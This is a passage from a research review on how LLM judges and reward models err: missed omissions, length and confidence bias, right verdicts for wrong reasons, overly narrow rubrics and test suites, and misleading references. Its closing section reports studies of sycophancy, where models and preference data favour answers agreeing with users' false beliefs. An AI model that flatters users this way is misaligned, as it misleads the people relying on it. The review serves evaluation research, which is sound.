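GPT-4o-mini chose the answer with the fabricated fact almost three times out of four. Five judges, including the four best overall, usually chose the answer that left out an essential condition. But there were only 30 omission pairs, and the confidence interval includes 50% for four of these five judges.

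Li and colleagues point out that the two judges with the best results on omissions are among the three weakest overall, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to how a judge handles omissions. The weak judges may not actually be noticing the omissions, though, since GPT-4o-mini's 52% is about what it would get by guessing.

Omissions may be hard to detect because the text contains nothing false. This may also explain why Qwen's process reward model reacted strongly when the question contradicted the solution but hardly at all when the question was missing. This explanation would also fit the natural errors described earlier, many of which were skipped steps.

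Li and colleagues also tested whether padding the wrong answer to twice its length changed the verdict, and they report results for 245 pairs that at least one judge had got wrong. Llama-3.3-70B judged both the plain pair and a more polished version correctly 74% of the time, but it judged both the plain and padded versions correctly only 32% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, both figures were 85%. Some judges are evidently swayed by length, unlike the process reward models above.

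Reward models can also score overclaims too highly. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one altered. On average, they scored the good answer higher in 68–84% of pairs. When the alteration was to remove hedges, the figure was only 40% for FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-8B and 21% for GRM-Llama-3.2-3B. Removing hedges doesn't always make an answer worse, because some are unnecessary. But a model that ignored hedges would be closer to 50% than to 21%, so GRM-Llama-3.2-3B seems to favour confident wording.

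High accuracy on planted errors may not carry over to natural ones. The correct text around a planted error often contradicts it, whereas a strong generator's own mistakes may leave no contradiction. How hard planted errors are to detect also depends on which model plants them. Li and colleagues found that judges were up to 40 percentage points less accurate on errors planted by a Claude model than on those planted by GPT-4o, even though both sets had the same ratings for subtlety. The judges' ranking stayed similar for most kinds of error, so these tests are better for comparing judges than for estimating their error rates in use.

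### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge that guesses between two answers will be right half the time, so Li and colleagues checked whether explanations for correct verdicts named the planted error. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded 100 explanations from each of seven judges and marked 622 of the 700 as naming it. A person reviewed the other 78 and found 10 more that did, raising the share to 90%. On the harder pairs that at least one judge had got wrong, the share ranged from 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but these figures rest on very few explanations.

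Judges' reasons look much worse on ordinary preference data, where a verdict counts as right if it matches people's choice and answers can differ in many ways. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured this with HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts explained their preferences. They split each expert's explanation into separate points and had the judge list its five most important reasons. Another model then matched the two lists, using each reason at most once. Their measure, rationale consistency, is the average share of the experts' points that the judge's reasons matched.

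In one example, a user asked for advertisements for a game called "Tips", with a limit of 100 characters. Experts preferred the second of two responses, partly because the first exceeded the limit and left out the game's name. OpenAI's o3 gave both reasons and matched three of the experts' four points. The smaller o3-mini chose the same response but matched none of the points. It praised the emoji and the heading "Under 100 Characters" without checking the lengths.

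Across the dataset, o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models tested reached only about 0.4. Because a judge can give a valid reason that the experts didn't mention, a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 60% of its reasons were wrong. The limit of five reasons also makes a perfect score impossible when the experts made six or seven points.

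Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, use a stricter yes-or-no measure. Gemini 3 Pro compares the judge's explanation with a reference explanation and decides whether it identifies the main reason for the preference. Spurious correctness is the share of right verdicts whose explanations fail this check. The fidelity score is the share of all verdicts that are right and pass it, so

fidelity score = accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness).

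On HelpSteer3, the specialised generative judge RRM-32B and the general model Qwen3-14B had nearly the same accuracy (74.7% and 74.1%). But RRM-32B had a higher rate of spurious correctness (59.0% compared with 40.0%), and therefore a lower fidelity score (31% compared with 44%).

The results for Google's models need some caution because Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations, here by combining several experts' reviews, and also graded the matches. It had the lowest spurious correctness, 5.6%, which may be partly because its explanations were worded like the references it wrote.

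Lai and colleagues also compared versions of the same models with and without extended reasoning before the judgment. The table gives percentages for HelpSteer3.

| Judge | Accuracy: no extended reasoning | Accuracy: extended reasoning | Spurious correctness: no extended reasoning | Spurious correctness: extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 20.5 | 11.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.4 | 79.9 | 15.7 | 12.5 |
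| Qwen3-4B | 72.8 | 72.5 | 44.8 | 34.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.9 | 77.5 | 24.9 | 29.5 |

Extended reasoning changed accuracy by less than two points. It improved the reasons three models gave but made DeepSeek's worse, and the same pattern held on the other two datasets. The two Qwen models are separate releases with different training, so reasoning may not explain all of the difference between them.

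Rewarding a judge only for right verdicts doesn't reliably improve its reasons. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but spurious correctness also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. Rewarding it only when both the verdict and the explanation were right lowered spurious correctness to 29.2% and raised accuracy to 76.3%. In a similar experiment by Wang, Liu and colleagues, rationale consistency was 37% when they rewarded both reasons and verdicts and 25% when they rewarded only verdicts.

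### Why the gap is larger in judging than in solving

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared how often models give right answers with flawed reasoning when judging and when solving problems. On HelpSteer3 pairs, the rate of right verdicts with flawed critiques was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-7B. When models solved problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare.

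The researchers attribute the difference to the number of possible answers. A mathematics problem has so many that a faulty method seldom produces the right one, while a comparison has only two. Suppose a judge with accuracy a either identifies the real reason for a preference or guesses at random. All its wrong verdicts are then wrong guesses, and it guesses right as often as wrong, so lucky guesses make up (1 − a)/a of its right verdicts. At an accuracy of 78%, that is 28%.

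Guessing can't explain all the results, though. With an accuracy of 74.7%, RRM-32B would have a spurious correctness of 34% by this formula, but its actual figure is 59.0%. It may often rely on a feature, such as formatting, that happens to go with the better answer. Some of its reasons may also be valid but missing from the reference explanation.

The gap between reaching the right final answer and producing a correct solution can also be large. On the Olympiad problems described earlier, none of DeepSeek R1's solutions with right final answers was fully correct. MATH-500 is much easier, so models can usually solve its problems by valid methods.

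All these measures assume that an explanation shows how the judge reached its verdict, which needn't be true. A judge may favour an answer for its format and then give a more acceptable reason, or find the error but mention something else. A direct test would be to change the feature cited in the explanation. If removing the emoji from the second advertisement didn't change o3-mini's verdict, the emoji were probably not the cause.

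### Missing an error or giving it little weight

A judge that prefers a wrong answer may have missed the error, or it may have detected the error but given it less weight than some advantage, such as detail. If it missed the error, it should also go wrong when asked only which answer is more correct. A reference solution should help it, but telling it to put correctness first should not. If it underweighted the error, it should identify the more correct answer when asked only about correctness, but still choose the other one overall. New instructions or weights should then fix the problem.

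*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 21 judges which answer was better in each of 50,013 pairs, and which had more of each of 87 attributes, such as detail, clarity and final-answer correctness. Each attribute had its own prompt. The judges saw the answers in both orders, and the study kept only attribute judgments that were the same both times.

They then estimated how much each attribute counted by fitting a model of each judge's overall choices:

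P(answer A preferred) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇).

Here d is 1 if the judge found more of the attribute in answer A, −1 if it found more in answer B, and 0 if it gave no consistent judgment. The weights w describe how strongly each attribute predicts the choice, b is a constant and σ is the logistic function.

The table shows how often two judges agreed about an attribute, in percent, and the attribute's average weight, ignoring its sign. A weight of 1 is the average for all 87 attributes.

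| Attribute | Agreement when judges chose the same answer | Agreement when they chose different answers | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer correctness | 91.9 | 66.0 | 3.94 |
| Factual accuracy | 86.9 | 64.2 | 1.15 |
| Logical validity | 89.6 | 67.7 | 0.76 |
| Verbosity | 93.5 | 92.5 | 0.80 |

When two judges chose different answers, they usually agreed on which one was wordier, so any disagreement about length was mostly about how much it should count. But they often disagreed about which final answer was more correct, even though correctness had the second-largest weight of all the attributes, after harmfulness. If one answer really was more correct, at least one of the two judges had misjudged it, so this pattern is closer to what missed errors would produce.

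However, a halo effect could produce the same pattern. A judge that favors an answer for its detail may also rate it as more correct, which would make underweighting look like a missed error. The figure for final-answer correctness also covers few cases. When two judges chose different answers, both gave consistent verdicts on final-answer correctness only 9.9% of the time. Many of the pairs come from open-ended tasks, which may have no final answer to compare.

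When judges chose different answers, they still agreed 86% of the time across all attributes, after the researchers excluded two judges with a strong position bias. This high figure depends on discarding inconsistent judgments. With a single reading of each attribute, judges agreed about 77% of the time, both on attributes and on the overall winner.

Cao and colleagues also swapped parts of their fitted models. A judge's own attribute judgments and weights predicted 82.2% of its choices. Accuracy fell to 79.9% with another judge's weights and to 73.9% with another judge's attribute judgments. This suggests that differences in attribute judgments matter more than differences in weights, but the researchers caution that the two substitutions are not equally large changes.

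Changing the weights alone corrected only some verdicts. Cao and colleagues fitted new weights to the reference verdicts for each source of data, and average agreement with those verdicts on new pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, which removed about a sixth of the original disagreement. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from debatable preferences or the simplicity of the fitted model rather than from missed errors.

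Two other findings support the explanation that judges miss errors rather than notice and underweight them. In the comparison by Wang, Wang and colleagues, judges that reached a wrong verdict almost never wrote a sound critique. If they had often seen the main problem and underweighted it, more of their critiques should have matched the human one, although a critique that buried the problem among other points might not count as a match. In the study by Krumdick and colleagues, giving judges a correct reference answer greatly improved their judgments on questions they couldn't answer themselves.

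The evidence suggests that judges prefer clearly wrong answers mainly because they miss the errors, but how they weight different attributes also matters. Cao and colleagues selected cases in which two judges agreed on at least 20 attributes and disagreed on none that both had judged consistently. The judges still chose different answers 14.5% of the time, compared with 21.8% when they disagreed on at least one attribute.

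How a judge weighs errors may matter most when an error leaves much of the answer intact. This could be why the Olympiad judges described earlier gave flawed proofs too many marks even with a reference solution. In Li and colleagues' hardest omission pairs, the worse answer left out an essential condition but had extra true statements, while the better one had a minor flaw. A judge could have noticed the omission and still preferred the worse answer. Asking it separately whether either answer left out an essential condition would help show whether it missed the omission or gave it too little weight.

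## Valid solutions that the judge's reference or rubric does not cover

Many judges compare each solution with a reference solution or award points from a rubric, and the person or model that wrote the reference or rubric usually had one or two methods in mind. A correct solution that uses another method may score poorly because its steps don't match anything in the reference or rubric.

### Two proofs about odd numbers

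Suppose the problem is to prove that the first n odd numbers sum to n². For n = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. The usual proof is by induction. The formula holds for n = 1, and if it holds for n, it also holds for n + 1, because adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, to n² gives (n + 1)². A rubric built on this proof might give 2 points for the base case and 5 for the inductive step.

Another proof writes the kth odd number, 2k − 1, as k² − (k − 1)². The sum becomes

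(1² − 0²) + (2² − 1²) + … + (n² − (n − 1)²),

where everything cancels except n² − 0². This proof is correct and complete, but it has no base case and no inductive step, so a judge that applies the rubric literally gives it 0 points. A faulty induction that checks n = 1 and then assumes the formula it needs to prove still earns 2 points. The wrong proof therefore outscores the correct one, which is an inversion. Any pass mark above 0 also makes the correct proof a false negative.

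Adding the cancelling proof to the rubric would fix this case, but the rubric would still not cover other valid proofs. A third proof, for example, is to write the sum twice, once forwards and once backwards. This gives n pairs that each add up to 2n, so twice the sum is 2n² and the sum is n².

A narrow rubric causes more false negatives when the generator often uses methods the rubric doesn't cover. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct solutions that use a method in the rubric and 30% of correct solutions that don't. If 90% of a generator's correct solutions use a method in the rubric, the false negative rate is 11.5%. If only half do, it is 37.5%.

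A direct test would give a judge several valid solutions to the same problem, each using a different method, and check whether the ones the rubric doesn't cover lose marks. The research problems described earlier come fairly close, with five correct solutions each, but the experts' low-scoring solutions were also terser than the models', which may have lowered their scores. A judge may also mark down an unusual method because it prefers familiar text, which the next section covers. Most of the evidence here is less direct because it concerns incomplete answer lists, faulty tests and wrong reference answers rather than unfamiliar methods.

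### Recognising acceptable answers and listing them

Someone who writes a rubric has to think of the valid methods in advance, whereas a judge only has to recognise one when it appears. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these two abilities in language models. In one test, a model saw 15 English words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". It either listed all the words that fit the rule or answered yes or no for each word separately. A program computed the correct answers. The models had to respond without extended reasoning.

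The researchers scored both tasks with F1, which is

2 × (correctly included items) / (included items + items that belong).

If five words fit the rule and a model lists four words, three of them correct, its F1 is 6/9, or 0.67. A perfect list scores 1. The table also shows a version with lists of numbers and rules such as "is prime".

| Model | Words: listing | Words: judging | Numbers: listing | Numbers: judging |
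|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Every model scored higher when it judged words separately than when it listed them, and the gap was still 0.2 to 0.3 for the largest model. Some of the gap came from copying errors, since 42% of the words that the 3B model listed were not among the 15 it was given. Letting the three smaller models tick a box for each word improved their lists, but they still scored 0.23 to 0.30 lower than with separate judgments.

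The models interpreted the rules correctly. When the three smaller ones wrote each rule as a short program instead of listing the words, the programs picked out the right words almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.98 to 1.00.

Writing a rubric is more like another of the tests, in which a model had to name every English word with a given meaning, without a list of candidates or a simple rule to apply. The Qwen models named between 23% and 58% of the synonyms listed in WordNet, a lexical database. By analogy, a model that would accept the cancelling proof might not think of it when writing a rubric, but the study didn't test this.

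Reviewing the list afterwards is a weak remedy. Chen and colleagues asked models to correct sets of synonyms, some with two wrong words added and others with two valid words removed. Qwen2.5-14B caught 86% of the wrong words but restored only 15% of the missing ones. Missing words are harder to fix because the reviewer has to think of them instead of checking words already on the page.

The 72B model restored 38% of the missing words, but mostly because it suggested more words overall. It proposed an average of 5.5 unsupported additions to lists that needed none, compared with about 1.1 for the smaller models. WordNet leaves out some synonyms, so a few of these additions may have been valid.

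To rule out that problem, the researchers repeated the test with the word lists and mechanical rules, using GPT-5.1 as the reviewer. It caught 94% of the wrong words and 64% of the missing ones, but it also proposed removals for 64% of the correct lists and additions for 54% of them. After subtracting these false alarms, its detection rate was 0.30 for wrong words and 0.09 for missing ones, and the confidence interval for the second figure included zero.

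Answer keys used in practice may have the same weakness. Chen and colleagues ran a school-assessment system in which models wrote the answer keys for fill-in questions. A commercial evaluator attributed 316 failures to answers missing from the key and 33 to wrong answers in it. This ratio is only rough, because the evaluator repeated a "fail" verdict on fill-in questions only 25% of the time when it regraded them.

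### Test suites that reject correct programs

In programming, a model can write a test suite, which runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with expected outputs. A good suite accepts any correct program, whatever method it uses. Chen and colleagues had models write suites for the 164 problems in HumanEval+, a programming benchmark, from the problem descriptions alone. They ran the suites on 2,464 programs written by two Qwen models. Of these programs, 1,560 had passed the benchmark's own thorough tests. The models that wrote the suites also judged the same programs directly.

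| Model | F1 as a judge | Correct programs its suites accepted | Wrong programs its suites rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.76 | 33% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.85 | 19% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.74 | 29% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.90 | 42% | 97% |

The suites therefore had false negative rates of 58–81% and false positive rates of only 2–6%. Few of these errors could be inversions, because an inversion requires a wrong program to pass. More often, a correct program and a wrong one both failed, so they tied.

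Newer models had the same problem. The test suites that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote without extended reasoning accepted 36% and 44% of the correct programs, respectively. Better prompts helped Qwen2.5-14B, but even with the best of four prompts, its suites accepted only about half of the correct programs.

These rejections had little to do with unusual methods. In a separate set of 164 test suites written by Qwen2.5-14B, 115 ran properly but rejected even the benchmark's own reference solution, because the model had got an expected output wrong or invented a requirement. Such tests reject correct programs whatever method they use. The result is strong evidence that models write checkers that are too narrow, but weaker evidence that they overlook valid strategies.

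In a follow-up that is more relevant to the choice of method, the researchers collected 1,781 correct programs from three other model families and ran some of the better suites on them. The suites had rejected 1.0–5.9% of the correct Qwen programs but rejected 6.4–16.1% of the new ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that the suites depended on incidental features of one way of writing the program. The new programs covered only 142 of the problems, so differences between the problems may explain some of the increase.

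### Removing bad checkers, and what it costs

A simple safeguard is to run each suite on a program already known to be correct and discard the suite if it rejects that program. In the main HumanEval+ experiment, this lowered the share of correct programs that the Qwen models' suites rejected from 58–81% to 1–5%, but only 20–39% of the suites were kept. For Mistral-7B, a weaker model, only 5% were kept, and a quarter of those accepted every program, right or wrong.

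Most of the discarded suites were repairable. The researchers replaced each wrong expected output with the known-correct program's output and reran the check. In the separate set written by Qwen2.5-14B, this raised the share of usable suites from 21% to 69%. The usable suites still rejected about 95% of wrong programs, so the model had chosen good inputs and mainly got the expected outputs wrong. Across four models, the repair produced 3.3 to 10.6 times as many usable suites.

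All the test suites that still failed required the program to raise an error on certain inputs, although this requirement was not in the problem description. Correcting the expected values can't remove such a requirement.

Both remedies require a correct program to start from, which may be what the user wants a model to write. A model's own checks are not a good substitute. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had models list the items in a set ten times, combine the lists and then judge each item. The combined lists contained at most 55% of the items that belonged, and the final lists were no better overall than a single attempt.

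The choice of known-correct solution matters more for a rubric. The induction rubric gives full marks to the induction proof it came from, so exposing its gap requires checking it against a different proof, such as the cancelling proof.

### When reasoning closes the gap

The results so far come from models that responded without extended reasoning. On the word lists, even a low reasoning setting nearly removed the difference between listing and judging. GPT-5.1's F1 for listing rose from 0.67 to 0.98, matching its judging score. Claude Opus 4.8's rose from 0.88 to 0.96, slightly below its judging score of nearly 1. A model that reasons first can apply the rule to one word at a time before it writes the list.

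Reasoning helped less reliably with test suites. On 80 of the programming problems, it raised the share of correct programs that Claude's suites accepted from 49% to 79%. For GPT-5.1, the share fell from 39% to 32%, which could be chance. Chen and colleagues attribute the contrast to the model having to work out the expected behaviour from a written description and examples, without a ready-made rule. They tried only the low reasoning setting, so more reasoning might help further.

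Writing a rubric is like the programming task in that a model can't test every possible proof, although more time to think could help it come up with a few more.

### When the reference answer is wrong

As Krumdick and colleagues found, a wrong reference can make a judge reject correct answers. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,151 physics questions from school exams and university textbooks. Three people marked GPT-3.5's answers to the questions. Five newer models then marked the same answers with no solution, with the correct solution, and with a false one. To make the false solutions, the researchers had a model change the correct answer, for example by flipping its sign or multiplying it by 10.

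The table shows the average error of the five judges' combined mark, as a share of the marks available.

| What the judges saw | Average error |
|---|---|
| No solution | 12.7% |
| Correct solution | 8.3% |
| False solution | 31.6% |

Human markers gave full marks to 652 of the answers, so a judge could err on these only by taking off marks. Individual judges withheld about 4–12% of the marks when given no solution or the correct one, and 29–60% when given the false one. In five cases, all five judges gave zero to a fully correct answer to a question worth several marks.

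Even giving the judges the correct solution didn't help them grade fully correct answers. The combined judges withheld 7.9% of the marks for these answers without the solution and 8.4% with it, so the overall improvement came from the other answers. Cases where all five judges completely disagreed with the human graders followed the same pattern. With the solution, worthless answers that got full marks from every judge fell from 13 to 2, but fully correct answers that got zero from every judge rose from 9 to 12.

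The second change is too small to mean much by itself, but the examples suggest why a reference might not help. One question is how much longer a 100-metre soccer field is than a 100-yard football field. The textbook's answer is 9.4 yards, and the judges rejected 9.361 yards. Another is roughly how many books a library can hold, which has a range of reasonable answers. A reference that gives only one of them doesn't show how far an acceptable answer may differ from it.

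The experiment shows that these judges deferred to a reference instead of checking the physics. It is less informative about unfamiliar methods, because the false solutions changed only the answers. The researchers had also told the judges to mark strictly against the supplied solution. Because the study included only one answer to each question, it can't show whether a false solution causes judges to score a wrong answer above a correct one.

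### When a correct reference does harm

A correct reference can still mislead a judge if it is only one of many good answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) had judges look for errors in texts written by language models and varied what the judges could see. For news summaries, seeing the original article raised the judges' precision, the share of their complaints that pointed to a real error. Adding a correct reference summary next to the article removed 82% of that gain.

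If the article had raised precision from 20% to 30%, for example, the reference summary would have lowered it to about 22%. A plausible explanation is that judges treated differences from the reference as errors. Two good summaries of an article can select different facts, so a true statement may be missing from the reference.

The reference summary was also a poor replacement for the article. A judge given only the summary had a balanced accuracy of 0.552, compared with 0.565 for a judge given neither text (chance is 0.5). On questions with a single right answer, however, a reference helped, as in the study by Krumdick and colleagues.

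Kumar and colleagues found that giving the judge a plausible but wrong document raised the number of unfounded complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. In another experiment, which varied four kinds of input, telling the judge the requirements the answer had to meet reduced unfounded complaints the most, by 3.6 per error-free answer.

That last result suggests that giving the judge a statement of what the proof must establish could keep it from favouring one method. Such a statement applies to all three proofs about odd numbers, whereas a reference solution shows only one. But it gives the judge less help in spotting a false step, and a proof is harder to check than most sentences in a summary.

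### Grading proofs with a reference and a marking scheme

A proof problem lies between these cases because it has one statement to prove but often several ways to prove it. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru et al., 2025) collected 435 model-written proofs of 145 competition problems in a dataset called ProofBench. Experts marked each proof from 0 to 7. Language models then marked the same proofs with a reference solution, a rubric for that problem, both or neither.

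The table gives the average error in marks, with the average bias in brackets (positive if the judge was too generous).

| Judge | Neither | Reference only | Marking scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 (+0.92) | 1.33 (+0.48) | 1.07 (−0.38) | 0.96 (−0.01) |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 (+1.03) | 1.40 (+0.80) | 1.02 (−0.18) | 1.06 (+0.30) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 (+1.50) | 1.91 (+1.29) | 1.14 (+0.15) | 1.34 (+0.63) |
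| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 (+2.58) | 2.74 (+2.45) | 1.30 (+0.42) | 1.36 (+0.73) |

All four judges graded much too generously without a reference or marking scheme. The marking scheme corrected most of this, while the reference alone corrected less. Having both was best for o3, but the other three did slightly better with only the marking scheme.

The extra material lowered some marks and raised others. With neither document, o3 gave poor proofs (which experts had marked 0 to 2) an average of 1.7 marks too many, but it gave good proofs (marked 5 to 7) 0.8 marks fewer than with both. A marking scheme can therefore help a judge recognise a good proof, at least when the proof reaches the points that the scheme rewards.

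Part of the improvement may come from o3 using the same marking schemes as the experts. Its average error rose from 0.96 to 1.16 marks with new schemes from the model that wrote the originals, and to 1.20 with schemes o3 wrote itself. Both are still below the 1.33 marks with only the reference, so schemes the experts had not used also helped.

The schemes show how a rubric can become tied to one method. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them from the reference solutions, and experts considered about 85% of them reasonable. But an expert who reviewed them said that partial credit usually followed the official solution's steps. For one Olympiad problem, the competition's own scheme gave partial credit according to how strong a bound the student had proved. The model's scheme gave it for steps along the official route, so a student who proved a useful bound in another way could miss that credit.

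### Two rules for handling other methods

Ma and colleagues told their judge how to mark solutions that use a valid method not in the marking scheme. The judge should match each step to a point in the scheme that has the same logical role, and award the marks for that point. It should not deduct marks for a missing step that the method doesn't need. Mathematical validity takes priority over both the scheme and the reference solution.

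This works well for the cancelling proof about odd numbers. The identity 2k − 1 = k² − (k − 1)² takes the place of the inductive step and the leftover 0² takes the place of the base case, so the proof can earn all 7 points. The proof that adds the sum to its reverse is harder to match, because no part of it acts as a base case or an inductive step. A complete version should still get full marks because validity takes priority, but the scheme gives the judge little help in deciding how many marks an incomplete version deserves.

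Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *REFGRADER*, try to find a reference that uses a similar method. They collected many solutions to each problem from an online forum and built a grading procedure with five steps:

1. A model sorts the reference solutions into groups of similar ones.
2. It finds the group closest to the solution it has to grade.
3. It breaks that reference down into its main ideas and smaller steps.
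4. It divides 7 points among those steps to make a rubric.
5. It looks for errors in the solution and awards points from the rubric.

In the odd-numbers example, the judge would grade a cancelling proof against other cancelling proofs. This widens the range of methods that can earn marks without making the judge more lenient. It works only if someone has published a solution by that method, which is more likely for a well-known competition problem than for new research.

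The last step has a stricter rule than ProofBench. If a solution contradicts the reference, the judge treats the solution as wrong at that point. This is sound if the reference is correct and the contradiction is real, but different notation can look like a contradiction. One proof may write the odd numbers as 2k − 1 starting from k = 1, while another writes them as 2k + 1 starting from k = 0, and both are correct. If the reference contains an error, the rule penalises correct solutions, as happened in the physics experiment.

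The procedure brought the marks given by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge in this study, closer to those of human graders. On solutions to problems from two 2025 Olympiads, the judge's average error was 2.32 marks without references and 2.27 with a similar reference but no rubric. The basic five-step version lowered the error to 1.49, and a version that gave points for proving the reference's intermediate results or equivalent ones lowered it to 1.26. On a second set, with problems from the IMO shortlists, the errors were 1.76, 1.58, 1.26 and 1.20, in the same order.

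Most of the gain therefore came from the rubric and not from the matched reference alone. Crediting equivalent results may help solutions that reach the same milestones by another route, but the averages can't show this because they combine solutions that use different methods. They also can't show whether Mahdavi and colleagues' rule about contradictions is better or worse than ProofBench's matching rule, because the two studies used different solutions and grading procedures.

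### What a more flexible rule lets in

A more flexible rule lets a judge accept more valid alternative solutions, but also more flawed ones. Ma and colleagues compared a flexible instruction, which included their matching rule, with a strict one that told the judge to follow the marking scheme literally. In both cases, the judges had the reference solution and the marking scheme. The last two columns show how closely each judge's ranking of the proofs for a problem matched the experts' ranking, measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse.

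| Judge | Error: flexible | Error: strict | Bias: flexible | Bias: strict | Ranking: flexible | Ranking: strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 | 1.10 | −0.01 | −0.30 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 1.37 | 1.27 | +0.76 | +0.40 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 | 1.23 | +0.63 | +0.32 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

The strict instruction lowered all three judges' marks by 0.3 to 0.4 on average. This made o3's marks too low, but it brought the other two judges' marks, which had been too high, closer to the experts' marks. Ma and colleagues suggest that a strong judge can apply a marking scheme flexibly, while a weaker one needs firmer instructions to avoid giving too much credit.

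All three judges ranked the proofs slightly worse under the strict instruction, including the two whose marks became more accurate. One would expect this if the judges deducted marks from some valid alternatives as well as from flawed proofs. But the changes are small, Kendall's tau for o3 typically varied by about 0.02 between repeated runs, and each problem had only three proofs to rank. The results also don't separate standard methods from unusual ones, so they don't show whether valid alternatives lost marks.

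A similar effect may explain one result in the comparison of reference solutions and marking schemes. With only the marking scheme, o3 was too harsh by 0.38 marks, and adding the reference solution removed the bias. But the instructions changed too. The scheme-only prompt told the judge to follow the scheme exactly, while the prompt with both documents used the flexible instructions. When o3 had both documents and the strict instructions, it was still too harsh by 0.30 marks, so the change in instructions may account for most of the difference.

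Judges given flexible instructions still rewarded proofs that merely resembled the marking scheme. Ma and colleagues examined 50 proofs on which their best judge, based on o3, repeatedly differed from the experts by at least two points. Some received high marks because their sections and lemmas followed the scheme closely, even though the central claim was false. Others received too few marks because the judge penalised an early failed attempt, even though a later attempt in the same proof succeeded.

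A flexible grading rule is worth the extra false positives only if enough of the solutions that use unlisted methods are correct. Suppose that, among these solutions, a strict rule accepts 20% of the valid ones and 5% of the flawed ones, while a flexible rule accepts 80% and 25%. The table shows the results for 50 such solutions.

| Solutions by unlisted methods | Rule | Valid accepted | Flawed accepted |
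|---|---|---|---|
| 30 valid, 20 flawed | strict | 6 | 1 |
| 30 valid, 20 flawed | flexible | 24 | 5 |
| 5 valid, 45 flawed | strict | 1 | 2 |
| 5 valid, 45 flawed | flexible | 4 | 11 |

When most of the unusual solutions are valid, the flexible rule accepts 18 more valid solutions and 4 more flawed ones. When few are valid, it accepts 3 more valid solutions and 9 more flawed ones. On very hard problems, where most attempts fail, a person may therefore need to check the unusual solutions that a flexible judge accepts.

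## Studies of the data that judges are trained on

Some of a judge's errors may come from its training labels. If annotators preferred a wrong answer, or labelled a faulty step as correct, a judge that fits its training data perfectly will repeat the mistake. Researchers can look for such labels without running a judge.

Studying a judge's training data can only identify possible sources of error. The judge may not have learned a pattern found in that data, or may have learned it elsewhere, for example from the text used to train its underlying language model. To show that the labels cause an error, researchers have to train judges that differ only in their labels and compare their errors.

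### Answers that agree with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The researchers analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. They used GPT-4 to compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, then fitted a model to predict people's choices from those features. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors that an answer would be chosen, although truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6%.

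The researchers then collected 266 misconceptions and compared answers that agreed with each one to answers that corrected it. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

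These figures overstate how often this would happen in ordinary use. The bare corrections contained no details, so the 95% partly reflects a preference for fuller answers. The agreeing answers were also unusually persuasive, because the researchers picked each one from 4,096 candidates using another reward model. In another test, the Claude 2 reward model selected truthful answers more often when the conversation began with a request for truthfulness. It evidently detected some of the errors but normally gave them too little weight.

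Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked whether people prefer answers that agree with the user even when the user is wrong. They took up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept the 41,783 in which the user made a claim. A language model assessed whether each claim was valid and rated each answer's agreement with the user on a seven-point scale. In two checks, its verdicts matched human labels on 92–93% of items.

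The table shows the percentage of cases in which the preferred answer was more, equally or less agreeable than the alternative. The gap is "more" minus "less".

| Dataset | Who chose | More | Equally | Less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | crowd workers | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | users of a public website | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | annotators in five countries | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 | +1.5 |

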